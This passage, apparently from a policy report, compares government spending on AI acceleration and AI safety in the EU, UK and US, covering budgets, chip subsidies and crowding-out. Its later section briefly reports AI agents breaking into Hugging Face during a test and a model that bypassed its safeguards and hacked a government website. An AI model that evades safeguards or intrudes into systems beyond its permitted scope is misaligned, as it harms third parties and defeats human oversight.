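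The delay is a real retreat, and it gave industry part of what it wanted. The companies behind the €150 billion InvestAI pledge had asked for a two-year pause in parts of the Act, though the timing does not prove that the pledge led to the delay. The Commission said that the technical standards companies need to comply were not ready, and standards bodies had indeed missed their deadlines. Lobbying and late standards could both have contributed, and nobody outside the negotiations can easily tell how much each mattered.

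From 2 December 2026, the same law also bans AI systems for generating non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. In its proposal, the Commission also sought to move supervision of some AI applications from national authorities to the AI Office, which would strengthen the central regulator. Both steps suggest that the EU has not simply lost interest in regulating AI.

The amendments kept the main duties for frontier models. Developers must still assess and reduce systemic risks, and the AI Office received its power to impose fines on the original date. But people may wait another year or more for protection against an unfair hiring system. The charge that acceleration is displacing safety is therefore much stronger for everyday uses of AI than for the catastrophic risks that led governments to create safety institutes.

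The Commission denies that it has to choose between building AI and regulating it. It describes the gigafactories as a partnership for "trustworthy AI" and argues that Europe can compete by developing AI on its own infrastructure and under its own rules. The delay is hard to reconcile with this argument, because if clear rules make customers trust AI and buy more of it, postponing them should hurt European companies. The Commission can reply that rules without usable standards create confusion instead of trust. That is a plausible defence of a short delay, but it would be much harder to use for another postponement after the standards are ready.

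So far the EU has delayed both its high-risk rules and its gigafactories by about a year. The Commission had hoped to start choosing gigafactories at the end of 2025, but by late November 2026 it was still waiting for bids. The AI Office can already fine frontier developers, so anyone who argues that spending has displaced frontier regulation in Europe has to explain why the regulation came first.

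## United Kingdom: a well-funded safety institute inside a growth strategy

Britain's AI Security Institute lacks the legal powers of the EU's AI Office, but it is well funded for such a body. In 2025 the government planned to give it £60 million a year until 2029–30. At $1.30 to the pound, that is $78 million, almost eight times what Congress provided for the American testing centre in 2026. The money comes from a plan aimed mainly at economic growth, so the figure usually cited for British acceleration spending includes the Institute's budget.

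### What the £2 billion includes

The AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the government published in January 2025, is Britain's strategy for building more computing capacity and spreading the use of AI. In the 2025 spending review, then-chancellor Rachel Reeves allocated £2 billion to it for 2026–27 to 2029–30, Highways Magazine reported. £240 million of this is for the Institute, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The remaining £1.76 billion, which averages £440 million a year, is about seven times the Institute's share.

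The £2 billion also pays for a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource, a public computing service for researchers and companies, at a cost of over £1 billion. It provides up to £500 million for Sovereign AI, a government unit that backs British AI companies. If Sovereign AI gets its full amount, these two items and the Institute take up at least £1.74 billion. The rest has to cover university courses, fellowships and a fund for adopting AI in the public sector, among other things.

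The *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), sets out a different £2 billion, which is a ceiling on public compute spending up to 2030. It includes the same £1 billion or so for the AI Research Resource, plus up to £750 million for a national supercomputer in Edinburgh. The action plan's £2 billion has only about £260 million left, which is too little to include the Edinburgh machine. The two figures overlap by at least £1 billion, so together they come to at most £3 billion. Scientists will also use the Edinburgh machine for ordinary modelling and simulation, so only part of its cost is AI spending.

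Britain's main research funder, UKRI, has committed another £1.6 billion to AI for 2026 to 2030. But the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* says this includes UKRI's work for DSIT, some of which may already be in the action plan. One of UKRI's six priorities is "responsible and trustworthy AI", so a little of the money may also go to safety. Excluding the Institute, British acceleration spending over the four years is therefore between £1.76 billion and about £4.4 billion. The upper figure assumes that UKRI's money does not overlap with anything else.

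### Computing time for start-ups and for the Institute

DSIT plans to raise the capacity of the AI Research Resource from 21 "AI exaFLOPS" in 2025 to 420 by 2030. One exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations a second. The department will buy dedicated supercomputers and rent cloud capacity, and it expects annual spending to exceed £300 million in 2029. Much of the growth should therefore come towards the end of the decade.

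The Roadmap also predicts that demand for compute at the frontier of AI will grow 10,000-fold by the end of the decade. If that forecast is right, Britain's public capacity, even after a twentyfold expansion, will be 500 times smaller relative to frontier demand in 2030 than in 2025. DSIT expects private companies to supply the vast majority of the country's compute.

Researchers and companies can apply for general use of the resource or respond to calls on scientific priorities such as fusion and new materials. Two government bodies, the Institute and Sovereign AI, get guaranteed capacity and decide how to use it. The Institute needs it to evaluate models, attack them to find weaknesses, and analyse risks from the most advanced systems.

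The Roadmap gives no size for either share. If the Institute received 5% of a £1 billion resource, its computing time would be worth £50 million, not far below its annual budget. The published figures could therefore noticeably understate British safety spending and slightly overstate acceleration spending.

Sovereign AI passes its share on to start-ups. In about three months it received over 200 applications for more than 67 million GPU hours, according to its *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). A GPU hour is one GPU, the most common type of AI chip, running for an hour. The requested hours would keep about 7,600 chips busy for a year.

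Sovereign AI lists frontier models first among what applicants are building. Few applicants can have requested enough compute to train one, since the average request was for about 335,000 chip-hours, equivalent to 38 chips running for a year, though that average could include one or two very large requests. These figures also show only what start-ups requested, and they have good reason to ask for a lot of publicly funded computing time.

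Sovereign AI responded by doubling the compute available to the start-ups it supports, but did not give the amount. Some of the applicants may use "frontier" loosely, but the government is willing to help companies build frontier models on the same public resource that its Institute uses to test them.

### Data centres, company shares and chips

AI Growth Zones are sites where the government helps developers build very large data centres, mainly by making it easier to get land, power and grid connections. It had designated five by January 2026, according to its first-year progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan*. DSIT wants a core group of sites that can each serve at least 500 megawatts of demand by 2030, and at least one that exceeds a gigawatt. It forecasts that the country will need at least 6 gigawatts of AI-capable data centres by then, three times its 2025 capacity.

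The zones cost the Treasury very little. A commentator in IT Brief UK puts the investment at £5 million per zone, which would be £25 million for all five, while DSIT counted £44 billion of private investment in British AI data centres over the twelve months before the Roadmap. As with Portugal's promised grid connection, the help with power may be worth more than the money. DSIT says it is concentrating on projects that would otherwise not be feasible in Britain. That may well be true, but the companies might have built the same data centres in another country. A Data Centre Covenant, announced in October 2026, will set tests for what strategic data centres contribute to Britain.

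Sovereign AI's £500 million fund launched in spring 2026. It buys shares in British AI companies, starting with Callosum, which works on AI infrastructure, according to the UK government's *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan*. In November it joined a $70 million funding round for Agon, which is building a virtual battlefield for training and testing military AI. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* names several private investors in the same round, so Agon could probably have raised at least some of the money without the state. As with other equity stakes, the subsidy is smaller than the fund's £500 million. The Agon investment should be counted under military AI.

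The government also counts semiconductors among its priority technologies, but its recent measures are small and focus on British chip designers. The largest is an "advance market commitment" of up to £100 million, which the government announced in *AI to power national renewal as government announces billions of additional investment*. In such a commitment, the state promises to buy a product before anyone can supply it. A start-up can show the promise to investors, and the state pays nothing if the chips never arrive. If they do arrive, the subsidy is only what the state pays above their market value. Even if the full £100 million counted as subsidy, it would be a small fraction of the €5 billion that Germany offered a single factory in Dresden.

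### The Institute's budget and work

DSIT (2025) gave the Institute £66 million for 2025–26 and planned £60 million for each of the next four years. According to a footnote, the money is meant to maintain current operations. If prices rise by 2% a year, the budget for 2029–30 will buy about 16% less than the one for 2025–26. Over the four years from 2026–27, UKRI's budget grows by 8% in cash terms while the Institute's stays flat. DSIT describes all these figures as a guide and can move money between years.

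The government planned to increase public computing power twentyfold while the budget for testing AI slowly lost value. Unlike the American testing centre and the CHIPS Act, the Institute and the British compute programme share one allocation, so ministers could have moved money from one to the other. There is no evidence that they cut the Institute's budget to pay for compute.

DSIT's plan has a single line for the Institute that does not separate salaries from computing costs or research grants. At £150,000 per person, £60 million would pay for 400people. The real number must be lower, because the Institute also has to pay for equipment and outside research.

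The Institute's best-known results are about hacking. It tested Mythos, a model from the American developer Anthropic. The UK government's *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (2026) says that Mythos found critical software flaws that experts and automated tools had missed for more than two decades, but does not credit the Institute with the discovery. Later in the year, GPT-6.2 Astra solved the cyber test that the Institute had expected to use for months. Tests go out of date quickly in this field, and replacing them takes staff and computing time, so a budget that covers only current operations may not be enough to maintain the quality of testing.

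The Institute has also taken on new work. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published on 12 October, it was evaluating the latest models after working with their developers and the US government. It was also working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how Britain should respond to serious incidents involving AI agents, which could spread faster and more widely than the emergencies governments usually plan for. DSIT had set the Institute's budget a year earlier.

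### The Budget of October 2026

The government changed course after a series of incidents with AI agents. According to Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026), the new chancellor, John Healey, presented a Budget on 28 October 2026 with more than £700 million for AI. HM Treasury had published most of the details four days earlier in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Institute was to receive an additional £120 million.

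The Treasury did not say how many years the £120 million covers, although it did for some smaller items, such as £23 million over three years for an institute that studies the economics of AI. If the £120 million covers the three financial years from 2027–28, the Institute will have £100 million a year instead of £60 million. If it covers four years from 2026–27, the Institute will have £90 million a year. In both cases the total for 2026–30 rises by half, to £360 million.

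techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the technology industry's trade association, adds up the security measures to more than £415 million. Less than a third of that is for the Institute. Another £130 million is for cyber defence, as Stan (2026), in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*, also reported. It consists of £60 million for a National Cyber Shield, in which AI agents will help to defend British networks, and £70 million for a centre that will use AI tools to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Both projects may well make the country safer, but under the counting rules set out earlier they are adoption spending and belong on the acceleration side.

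The remaining £165 million is for biosecurity and is harder to classify. A new laboratory gets £100 million to detect and track biological threats with AI, and £65 million goes to wider surveillance and medical countermeasures. This spending could save many lives if someone used AI to make a biological weapon. It goes in the third column because it would also help against a natural epidemic and none of it makes an AI model less dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered the laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, a private contribution that probably costs the companies less than its stated value.

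techUK's £415 million excludes two other items. A National Agentic Security Unit gets £40 million to detect and investigate AI agents that operate outside their intended controls, which counts as safety spending. Hospitals, schools and local authorities get £24 million for ordinary cyber security, which counts as neither safety nor acceleration. Professional Security (2026), citing the Budget document, gives £154 million for cyber defences, which matches this £24 million plus the £130 million above.

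The Budget also gave Sovereign AI £140 million, but accounts of the split differ. The Treasury's release listed £60 million for the investment fund and £60 million for a procurement programme, in which the government becomes an early customer of British AI firms. These add up to only £120 million. techUK gives £80 million for procurement, which is probably the final figure, because the programme grew by that amount, from £100 million in the UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*, before the Budget, to £180 million in the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*, published on 2 December.

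Some of the procurement money may later count as safety spending, since the Treasury wants the programme to cover AI security and assurance. Neither of the first two contracts counts as safety spending. Arondite will help the Ministry of Defence run AI across its systems, and Doubleword aims to make the government's AI computing cheaper.

| Budget item | New money | Side |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Safety |
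| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | Safety |
| Sovereign AI fund and procurement | £140 million | Acceleration |
| AI tools for cyber defence | £130 million | Acceleration |
| Local AI partnerships, a prize and cross-government AI projects | £105 million | Acceleration |
| Chip design academy | £18 million | Acceleration |
| Biosecurity | £165 million | Third column |
| Cyber security in public services | £24 million | Third column |
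| AI Economics Institute | £23 million | Third column |

On this count, the Budget gave £393 million to acceleration and £160 million to safety, a ratio of about 2.5 to 1. Without the cyber defence tools, which many people would call security spending, the ratio is 1.6 to 1. The new money is split much more evenly than the £2 billion for the action plan, but much less of it is for AI safety than readers might infer from the £415 million figure.

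If the government spends all the new money by 2029–30, acceleration spending over the four years will be 5 to 12 times safety spending, depending mainly on how much of UKRI's money one counts. The American ratio was between 9 and almost 800 to 1, but most of that gap came from chip factories, so the two ranges are not directly comparable.

techUK had asked for more money for the Institute before the Budget and called the increase a "welcome win". It was less happy with the money for adoption. None of the growth measures helps companies with the upfront cost of AI, although techUK's polling in March 2026 found that cost to be one of the main barriers for firms of every size. The measures may therefore speed up adoption less than their total suggests.

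The increase in the Institute's budget may not last either. If the £120 million runs out before 2029–30, the budget will fall back to £60 million, just as annual spending on the AI Research Resource passes £300 million.

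## Do the two sides compete for resources, or help each other?

All four governments probably spend far more on acceleration than on safety, but the size of the gap depends on what one counts. The table shows the sums as yearly amounts in each government's own currency.

| Government | Acceleration per year | Safety per year | Ratio | Confidence in acceleration figure | Confidence in safety figure |
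|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $7.8 billion (chip factories) | $10 million (testing centre) | 780 to 1 | High | High |
| China | 12–69 billion yuan, or $1.6–9.5 billion (Big Fund, third phase) | Unknown | None | Low | None |
| European Union | €1–1.9 billion (EU-level money) | About €10 million | 100–190 to 1 | Low | Low |
| United Kingdom | £540 million–£1.2 billion | £100 million | 5–12 to 1 | Medium | Medium |

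For the American row, the $39 billion that Congress appropriated for chip factories averages $7.8 billion a year over five years, which is 780 times the $10 million the testing centre received in 2026. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the centre's real funding this year at about $15 million, because it also has a $10 million loan spread over two years. That lowers the ratio to 520. Counting chip money much more narrowly and safety research much more broadly lowers it to about 9.

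The other rows need more guesswork. The Chinese figure assumes that the Big Fund, which uses most of its capital to buy shares, spends that capital over five years. The lower end counts only the finance ministry's stake. The EU figure starts from the €1 billion a year that the Commission aimed to spend on AI, and the upper end adds a fifth of the €4.5 billion in chip money that the Commission manages. The EU safety figure is an estimate of what the AI Office's regulatory staff and testing contracts cost. The British row includes the October 2026 Budget and assumes that the government spends the new money by 2029–30.

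Even an exact ratio would prove little, because factories cost more than laboratories. Samsung's grant of about $4.7 billion for its Texas plants would fund the American testing centre for 470 years. If Congress cut the chip subsidy by nine-tenths, the ratio would fall to 78 without making the centre any better at finding dangerous capabilities. Comparing ratios between countries is also risky. The EU makes developers pay for much of the testing, and Britain's ratio is low partly because it doesn't subsidise large chip factories.

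### How much would be enough?

Calling a safety budget too small requires some idea of the right size. The best-known attempt to calculate it is *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. Jones assumes that companies will develop advanced AI anyway and asks what share of its income a society should spend to lower the chance that AI kills everyone.

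His model describes the risk as δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx), where x is spending, δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of the risk that spending can remove, and α is how effective the spending is. In the baseline case, δ₀ is 1% and φ is one half. Spending a year's GDP removes half of the removable part, so the risk falls from 1% to 0.75%. He values a life at $10 million, roughly the figure American agencies use in safety rules, and gives no weight to future generations.

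The optimal spending in the model is then 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would reduce the risk to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson's (2026) interview with Jones. That is about 40 times the yearly chip appropriation.

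However, the baseline result fails a simple check. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would cost 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per American at the $85,000 a head that Jones uses. The risk would fall by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. Even removing the whole 1% risk would be worth only $100,000. The model appears to compare one year's lost consumption with the risk reduction from ten years of spending. If all ten years of cost were included, the baseline would support no spending, since even the first and most effective dollar would save only about 40 cents' worth of life.

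The averages from the simulations probably have the same problem. Jones still claims in the published chapter that most scenarios justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year. That could be right if the risk is higher than 1%, if money reduces it more easily, or if future generations count, but the baseline numbers do not support it.

His way of valuing lives is still useful for judging small programmes. Jay Obernolte, the congressman behind the testing centre's bill, thinks the centre needs about $100 million a year, or $900 million more over ten years than its present budget would provide. With 340 million Americans valued at $10 million each, the increase would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of extinction by about one in four million. Supporters of a useless programme could easily claim a reduction that small. The calculation supports a bigger testing budget only if the tests lead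 someone to fix or withhold a dangerous model.

Other benchmarks give different answers. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, estimate that even if the risk is very low, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid it. But they compare a risky future with a perfectly safe one, so their figure is the value of complete safety, which no available policy provides. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Gordon and Loeb's 2002 rule from information security. Under broad assumptions, an organisation should spend at most about 37% of its expected loss on protection, and often much less. For a 1% risk valued at $100,000 a person, the ceiling would be $37,000 a person, or about 4% of GDP a year for ten years.

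Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, accepts that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk, but doubts that governments will spend nearly as much as Jones recommends. The value usually placed on a life comes from areas such as car and air safety, where a country's spending mainly protects its own people. If American spending prevented human extinction, every other country would benefit without paying, so each country has a reason to let others pay. People also may not value preventing extinction at the sum of all the individual lives.

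Chevalier roughly calculates that American spending on deflecting asteroids implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the comparable figure from Jones. The asteroid figure shows what governments have been willing to pay, which may be less than they should. Still, the United States spent roughly $300 million on planetary defence in 2025, thirty times the testing centre's budget, even though she puts the danger far below Jones's estimate for AI. This ratio has the same weakness as the one for chip factories, because spacecraft are also expensive.

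Some critics reject the premise. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that claims of existential risk lack empirical support and distract from surveillance and the concentration of power. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that this line of research takes for granted that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. The answer depends heavily on the size of the risk, since even in Jones's own version of the model, the best amount to spend is zero if the starting risk is 0.1%. But safety institutes also test whether models can help with hacking, and that work can be worth paying for even if extinction is impossible.

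In 2024 Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use (cited in Gan, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, 2026). That would mean a ratio of other spending to safety spending of at most 2 to 1. The new money in Britain's October Budget came to about 2.5 to 1, though much of it is not for research, and the four-year totals are much further from the target. The proposal doesn't show that a third would be enough, but it is a better yardstick for a research programme than the price of a chip factory because it compares similar kinds of work.

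### Money

The published budgets do not show any government cutting a safety body to pay for subsidies. The closest case is the United States, where the testing centre's budget stayed flat while the Commerce Department paid billions to chipmakers.

The record fits other explanations better than crowding out. Transformer reports that a House rule stops bills from giving an agency more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. The ceiling for the centre is $20 million, the same amount Obernolte's bill would authorise. The rule applies regardless of how much Commerce spends on chips. The chip money also comes from a separate appropriation, so cancelling a factory grant would not by itself give the testing centre any more money.

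The White House proposed cutting $993 million from the 2027 budget of NIST, the centre's parent agency, but its stated reasons were objections to diversity and climate programmes, according to FedScoop's *White House sets $75.7B topline IT budget for fiscal 2027*. It also asked for more money for the testing centre. Congress had already refused similar cuts to NIST for 2026. MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B 'Minibus' Funding Deal* reports that the agreement increased research funding in areas including AI and directed NIST to evaluate American and Chinese capabilities.

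NIST's proposed cuts to quantum and biotechnology research and the plans for the Genesis Mission are evidence that AI takes money from other science. That evidence is clearer than the evidence that chip and compute subsidies take money from AI testing.

Britain is a better place to look for direct competition, because the AI Security Institute and the public computing programme share one allocation. Ministers at first planned growth for computing but not for the Institute, then in October 2026 gave more money to both the Institute and acceleration. No published plan shows them considering whether to buy fewer computers and give the Institute more, though an opponent of the subsidies could still argue that the Institute would have received more that way.

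### Staff

People who can test frontier models are scarcer than money. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that companies pay them more, though FedScoop's account of his remarks gives no salary figures. Higher pay matters a lot to a small body. With $10 million a year for specialists, and nothing set aside for computing time, the centre could employ 40 at $250,000 each, including overheads, but only 20 at $500,000.

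Even so, the public bodies have hired some very good people. The American centre's head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead work at OpenAI on making models follow human intentions. Transformer reports that the British institute has almost six times the centre's funding and more than three times its staff. The institute has recruited well despite its lower pay, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri noted. Interesting work and early access to unreleased models probably make up for some of the pay gap.

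The subsidies are unlikely to explain much of that difference. A chip factory hires construction workers and process engineers, who would not otherwise be testing language models. Funds that invest in AI start-ups are more of a concern, because Britain's Sovereign AI can help a company hire the same researchers the Institute wants. But the largest AI companies would compete for those researchers anyway. Estimating how much the subsidies add would require data on which employers recruit the institutes' former staff and what they pay.

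The American centre has no permanent basis in law. Transformer suggests that giving it one could also attract more talent by making it more stable. This would cost very little, so it would not compete with other spending.

### Computing time

Competition for chips is easiest to see inside an AI company. Gan models a lab that uses 50% of its compute to develop stronger models, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. Any extra compute for safety has to come from the other two uses. If it comes from development, progress slows less than proportionally, with half the development share still giving about 71% of the original pace. If it comes from serving customers, new models arrive on time but people get less use out of the existing ones.

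What happens when development is finished determines whether customers lose less service, for a given reduction in risk, if the compute comes from them or from development. In the baseline, customers should give up the compute if they would later get more than 63.5% of it. Below that share, development should contribute too. These numbers come from a scenario that assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, so they are not forecasts. Gan also notes that, according to one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, which in the model means customers lose less service if the compute comes from development.

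Under the model, a government that pays firms to use more AI raises demand for chips that a lab could have used for safety research. An adoption subsidy could therefore crowd out private safety work without making any new AI model arrive sooner. This would matter most while chips are scarce. A chip subsidy would eventually ease the shortage, but only after the factories open.

Public compute mostly goes to users other than the Institute. Britain's AI Research Resource is free for researchers, businesses and start-ups, according to the UK government. Chancellor Rachel Reeves said in her speech at the AI Adoption Summit that Sovereign AI had supported six companies with computing time. The Institute's guaranteed capacity, whatever its size, means it does not have to compete with start-ups for compute each time it runs a test.

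Elsewhere, access depends on who applies and what the operator favours. The EU's AI Factories serve start-ups, researchers and public bodies, while Chinese cities give their vouchers to companies. Safety researchers at a university may benefit from an American or European public computer even though the government bought it mainly for growth. Those who do would be worse off if the government cancelled the machine and saved the money.

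### Does safety work speed up adoption?

Governments often go further and claim that safety work increases AI use. HM Treasury said that Britain's October security package would give investors confidence and help drive adoption. Turner's *UK Gov Launches £5M Challenge Fund to Strengthen AI Security* reported a similar justification for the Institute's earlier £5 million grant programme. The idea is that testing reduces accidents and misuse, which makes people trust AI more and firms more willing to buy it.

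Polls support the first part of this argument better than the last. *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) cites a poll in which 79% of Americans thought AI safety more important than having frontier models. Many people therefore care about safety, but they may still use a chatbot at work. In the same poll, 73% said they would oppose a data centre in their neighbourhood. Protests against data centres were mainly about electricity bills and noise, which testing a model for dangerous capabilities won't reduce.

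techUK's polling showed that upfront cost is among the main barriers businesses report to adopting AI. A small manufacturer that cannot afford new software will not buy it just because the Institute has checked whether the underlying model can help someone build a biological weapon. Fear of errors or leaked data may matter more to a bank or a hospital, but the institutes mainly test for much rarer and larger harms. Their work therefore affects an ordinary firm's decision to buy AI only indirectly.

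People also adopt AI in sensitive areas without waiting for proof that frontier models are safe. HM Treasury reports that AI helps British doctors analyse more than 210,000 chest X-rays a month, about a third of the health service's total, and that the tax authority's assistant handled around 6.3 million interactions in 2025–26. Neither figure shows why people use the systems. Patients may have no say in how a hospital reads an X-ray, and taxpayers may use the assistant because it is quicker than phoning.

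A better argument for the government's claim is that serious failures interrupt the use of technology. The Straits Times reported that governments and companies around the world shut down websites on 22 October 2026 after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a common programming language. Finding such dangers early could prevent expensive shutdowns. The British institute can already help developers before release. According to Transformer, OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the institute found.

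Government decisions can also interrupt adoption. In 2026 the American government temporarily blocked Mythos and Fable and delayed GPT-5.6, while its testing centre had only a minor role. Customers might face fewer sudden bans if officials had a tester they trusted and a clear procedure to follow, but better tests could also give officials more reasons to block a model.

Some programmes fund both safety and acceleration. Sovereign AI's £100 million procurement competition includes a challenge on testing the security of AI agents, run with the National Cyber Security Centre. The UK government expects the challenge to help organisations manage the risks of agents and adopt them safely. If the tools work, the same contract could make agents safer and give a British company a customer. This connects the two goals more directly than a general appeal to public trust does, because the buyer of an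 agent can use the tool.

None of this measures the effect of safety spending on adoption. A country with an institute may use more AI because it is richer or has more technology companies. A good study would need to compare similar firms, only some of which can buy AI systems that have been tested. The EU's delayed rules may make such a study possible, because the rules for sensitive uses such as hiring will apply eight months before the rules for AI in products such as medical devices. Researchers could compare how adoption changes in each group during those eight months, although hospitals and employers differ in many other ways.

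### After the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 AI agents made by OpenAI broke into the hosting company Hugging Face during a test, which OpenAI disclosed on 21 July. At a House hearing the next day, Obernolte described the break-in as a loss of control and used it to argue that the American testing centre's work was urgent, FedScoop reported. Kratsios presented the $5 billion for AI in science at the same hearing, Kovac reported.

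The demand for more safety money predates OpenAI's disclosure of the break-in. Obernolte already wanted $100 million for the centre in June, when the House Science Committee approved his bill, and the White House had asked for a larger testing budget before that. Roll Call covered the committee's vote almost a month before the disclosure. The incident gave supporters a vivid example but didn't change the amount they were asking for. By late November the centre still had no increase, because Congress had not agreed on a budget.

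On 24 October the British government announced an additional £120 million for its institute. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* put this at $161 million, which is about 16 times the American centre's annual appropriation. A year earlier, the government had planned to keep the institute's budget flat. Professional Security reported that the government argued in its Budget document that AI's benefits depend on trust and security, and that the risks grow as AI becomes more capable and widespread.

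The Hugging Face break-in was probably part of the reason, but by then there were several others. Anthropic models had also been involved in security incidents during tests. In September it emerged that an OpenAI model had bypassed its safeguards in training and hacked an Australian government health statistics website. The PHP shutdowns came two days before the British announcement. The Straits Times linked the funding to growing concern about these events, but the timing doesn't show how much each one contributed.

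Britain and the United States both learned of the break-in, but only Britain had increased its institute's funding by the end of November, so an alarming incident is not enough by itself to secure more funding. A British chancellor with a parliamentary majority can usually get a Budget passed within months, while an American increase needs agreement between both chambers of Congress and the president. The difference may be due more to how the countries make budgets than to how seriously their politicians take the danger.

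Neither government paid for safety by cutting acceleration. Britain's Budget added £393 million for acceleration alongside £160 million for safety, and the American chip programme continued as before. This is evidence that politicians can increase both by spending more overall or taking money from other fields. Britain would face a harder choice if the science department's total budget had to fall, because the Institute and the public computers would then compete for less money.

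## Do the subsidies speed up frontier AI?

Subsidies could hinder safety work even if they take no money from testing institutes, because testers have less time to prepare if more capable models arrive sooner. For a chip grant to have that effect, a company must build a factory it would not otherwise have built. The factory must make chips that AI developers can use, developers must get more compute as a result, and the extra compute must produce a more capable model. The effect can shrink at each step. American chip subsidies have probably changed where companies make chips more than how many they make, and most of the subsidized factories are unfinished.

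### From a factory to a model

About 59% of the American award money went to projects for leading-edge logic chips, the kind that do the computation for AI. The Congressional Research Service puts the share for leading-edge memory at about 20% and for older kinds of chip at 10%. The 59% figure overstates the help for AI, because phones and laptops also use logic chips. Demand is also uncertain. Intel postponed the opening of its Ohio factory from 2026 to 2030, and in July 2025 it repeated that it might cancel the project if it could not find more customers.

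A new factory takes two to five years to become operational, according to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2025). The expected completion dates for the first 40 projects run from November 2024 to October 2033. In July 2025, companies expected to finish 8 of the 40 by the end of 2026 and 27 by the end of 2028. By April 2026, nine project milestones were past their expected dates, though none had missed its contractual deadline. One company had delayed two projects by two years to add another that would open sooner.

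If memory or packaging becomes the bottleneck, more logic chips will not give AI developers much more compute. Micron has delayed its first New York memory factory from 2028 to 2030, and Amkor's packaging plant in Arizona has slipped from 2027 to 2028.

Extra compute also has diminishing returns. In Gan's model of an AI lab, the pace of progress rises with the square root of the compute used for development, so 10% more compute would make progress about 5% faster.

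### Would companies have built the factories anyway?

Before making each award, Commerce tried to answer this question by estimating how much money would make the project profitable enough for the company to invest, after counting the tax credit and any state or local aid. A company seeking a bigger grant has a reason to understate its expected profits, so Commerce negotiated profit-sharing agreements for 27 of the 40 projects. However, it set the thresholds for sharing profits so far above the forecasts that it generally did not expect to collect anything, and GAO reports that Commerce has since dropped the agreements for two projects.

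For its newer grants to suppliers of materials and equipment, Commerce also considers how much a project needs public money to be viable in the United States. This criterion tests whether the subsidy changes a project's location, so a factory that would otherwise have opened in Taiwan or South Korea easily meets it, even though the subsidy adds little to the world's supply of chips.

The evidence from individual factories is mixed. TSMC had started building its first Arizona factory before the CHIPS Act passed, yet received $2.9 billion for it. But GlobalFoundries reportedly waited for the Act before submitting construction plans for a second factory in New York state. TSMC delayed its second Arizona factory by at least a year and cited uncertainty about its award as one reason, though a company negotiating for a subsidy has an incentive to say so. TSMC later reportedly moved the start of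 production there from 2028 to 2027, which an executive attributed to demand for AI. TSMC and Micron have raised their planned investment far more than their grants, which suggests that demand, tax credits or trade policy now matters more to them than the awards.

### Evidence from hiring

The most careful study of the Act's effects so far, *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act* (Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen, 2025), looks at jobs. It compares 149 American counties that already had chip facilities with counties that had other high-tech industries, and 83 counties that had chip factories with counties whose chip facilities did not include a factory. Each comparison measures how chip employment changed after June 2021, when the Senate passed a forerunner of the Act. If employment in the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, the difference between their changes is the effect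 of the legislation.

Erten and colleagues estimate that the legislation added 110 chip jobs in each county with a chip facility, or 180 in each county with a factory. Both estimates imply about 15,000 to 16,000 jobs nationally, an increase of around 12% in the affected counties. The hiring began more than a year before Congress passed the Act and three years before the first award. Erten and colleagues think companies acted early because they expected the money. Chipmakers' shares rose unusually fast on 19 May 2021, the day after the forerunner bill appeared in the Senate. If they are right, studies that look for effects only after the first payments will miss some of them.

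Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, an economist who commented on the study, doubts that the Act explains all of this. The comparison counties had fewer than 3,000 chip jobs between them, so they are a poor guide to what chipmakers would have done without the Act. There was also a global chip shortage at the time, and German chip employment rose at about the same time as American chip employment, once he removed jumps caused by changes in classification. According to the study, however, the shortage was already acute months before the hiring began, and Canada saw no similar rise. But Canada is a weak comparison because its chip industry is only about a tenth the size of the American one.

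Chodorow-Reich also suggests that both explanations could be true. The shortage may have required chipmakers to expand somewhere, and the promise of subsidies may have led them to expand in the United States. This fits the evidence well, and it would mean that much of the subsidies' effect was to move expansion that would otherwise have happened in other countries.

Pinelopi Goldberg, another commentator, points out that the national increase in jobs had almost entirely disappeared by February 2025, after layoffs at Intel. She would judge the Act by whether the new factories produce chips, of what generation and at what cost. The job figures don't measure that, because a worker who makes chips for washing machines counts the same as one who makes AI processors.

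### Evidence from other countries

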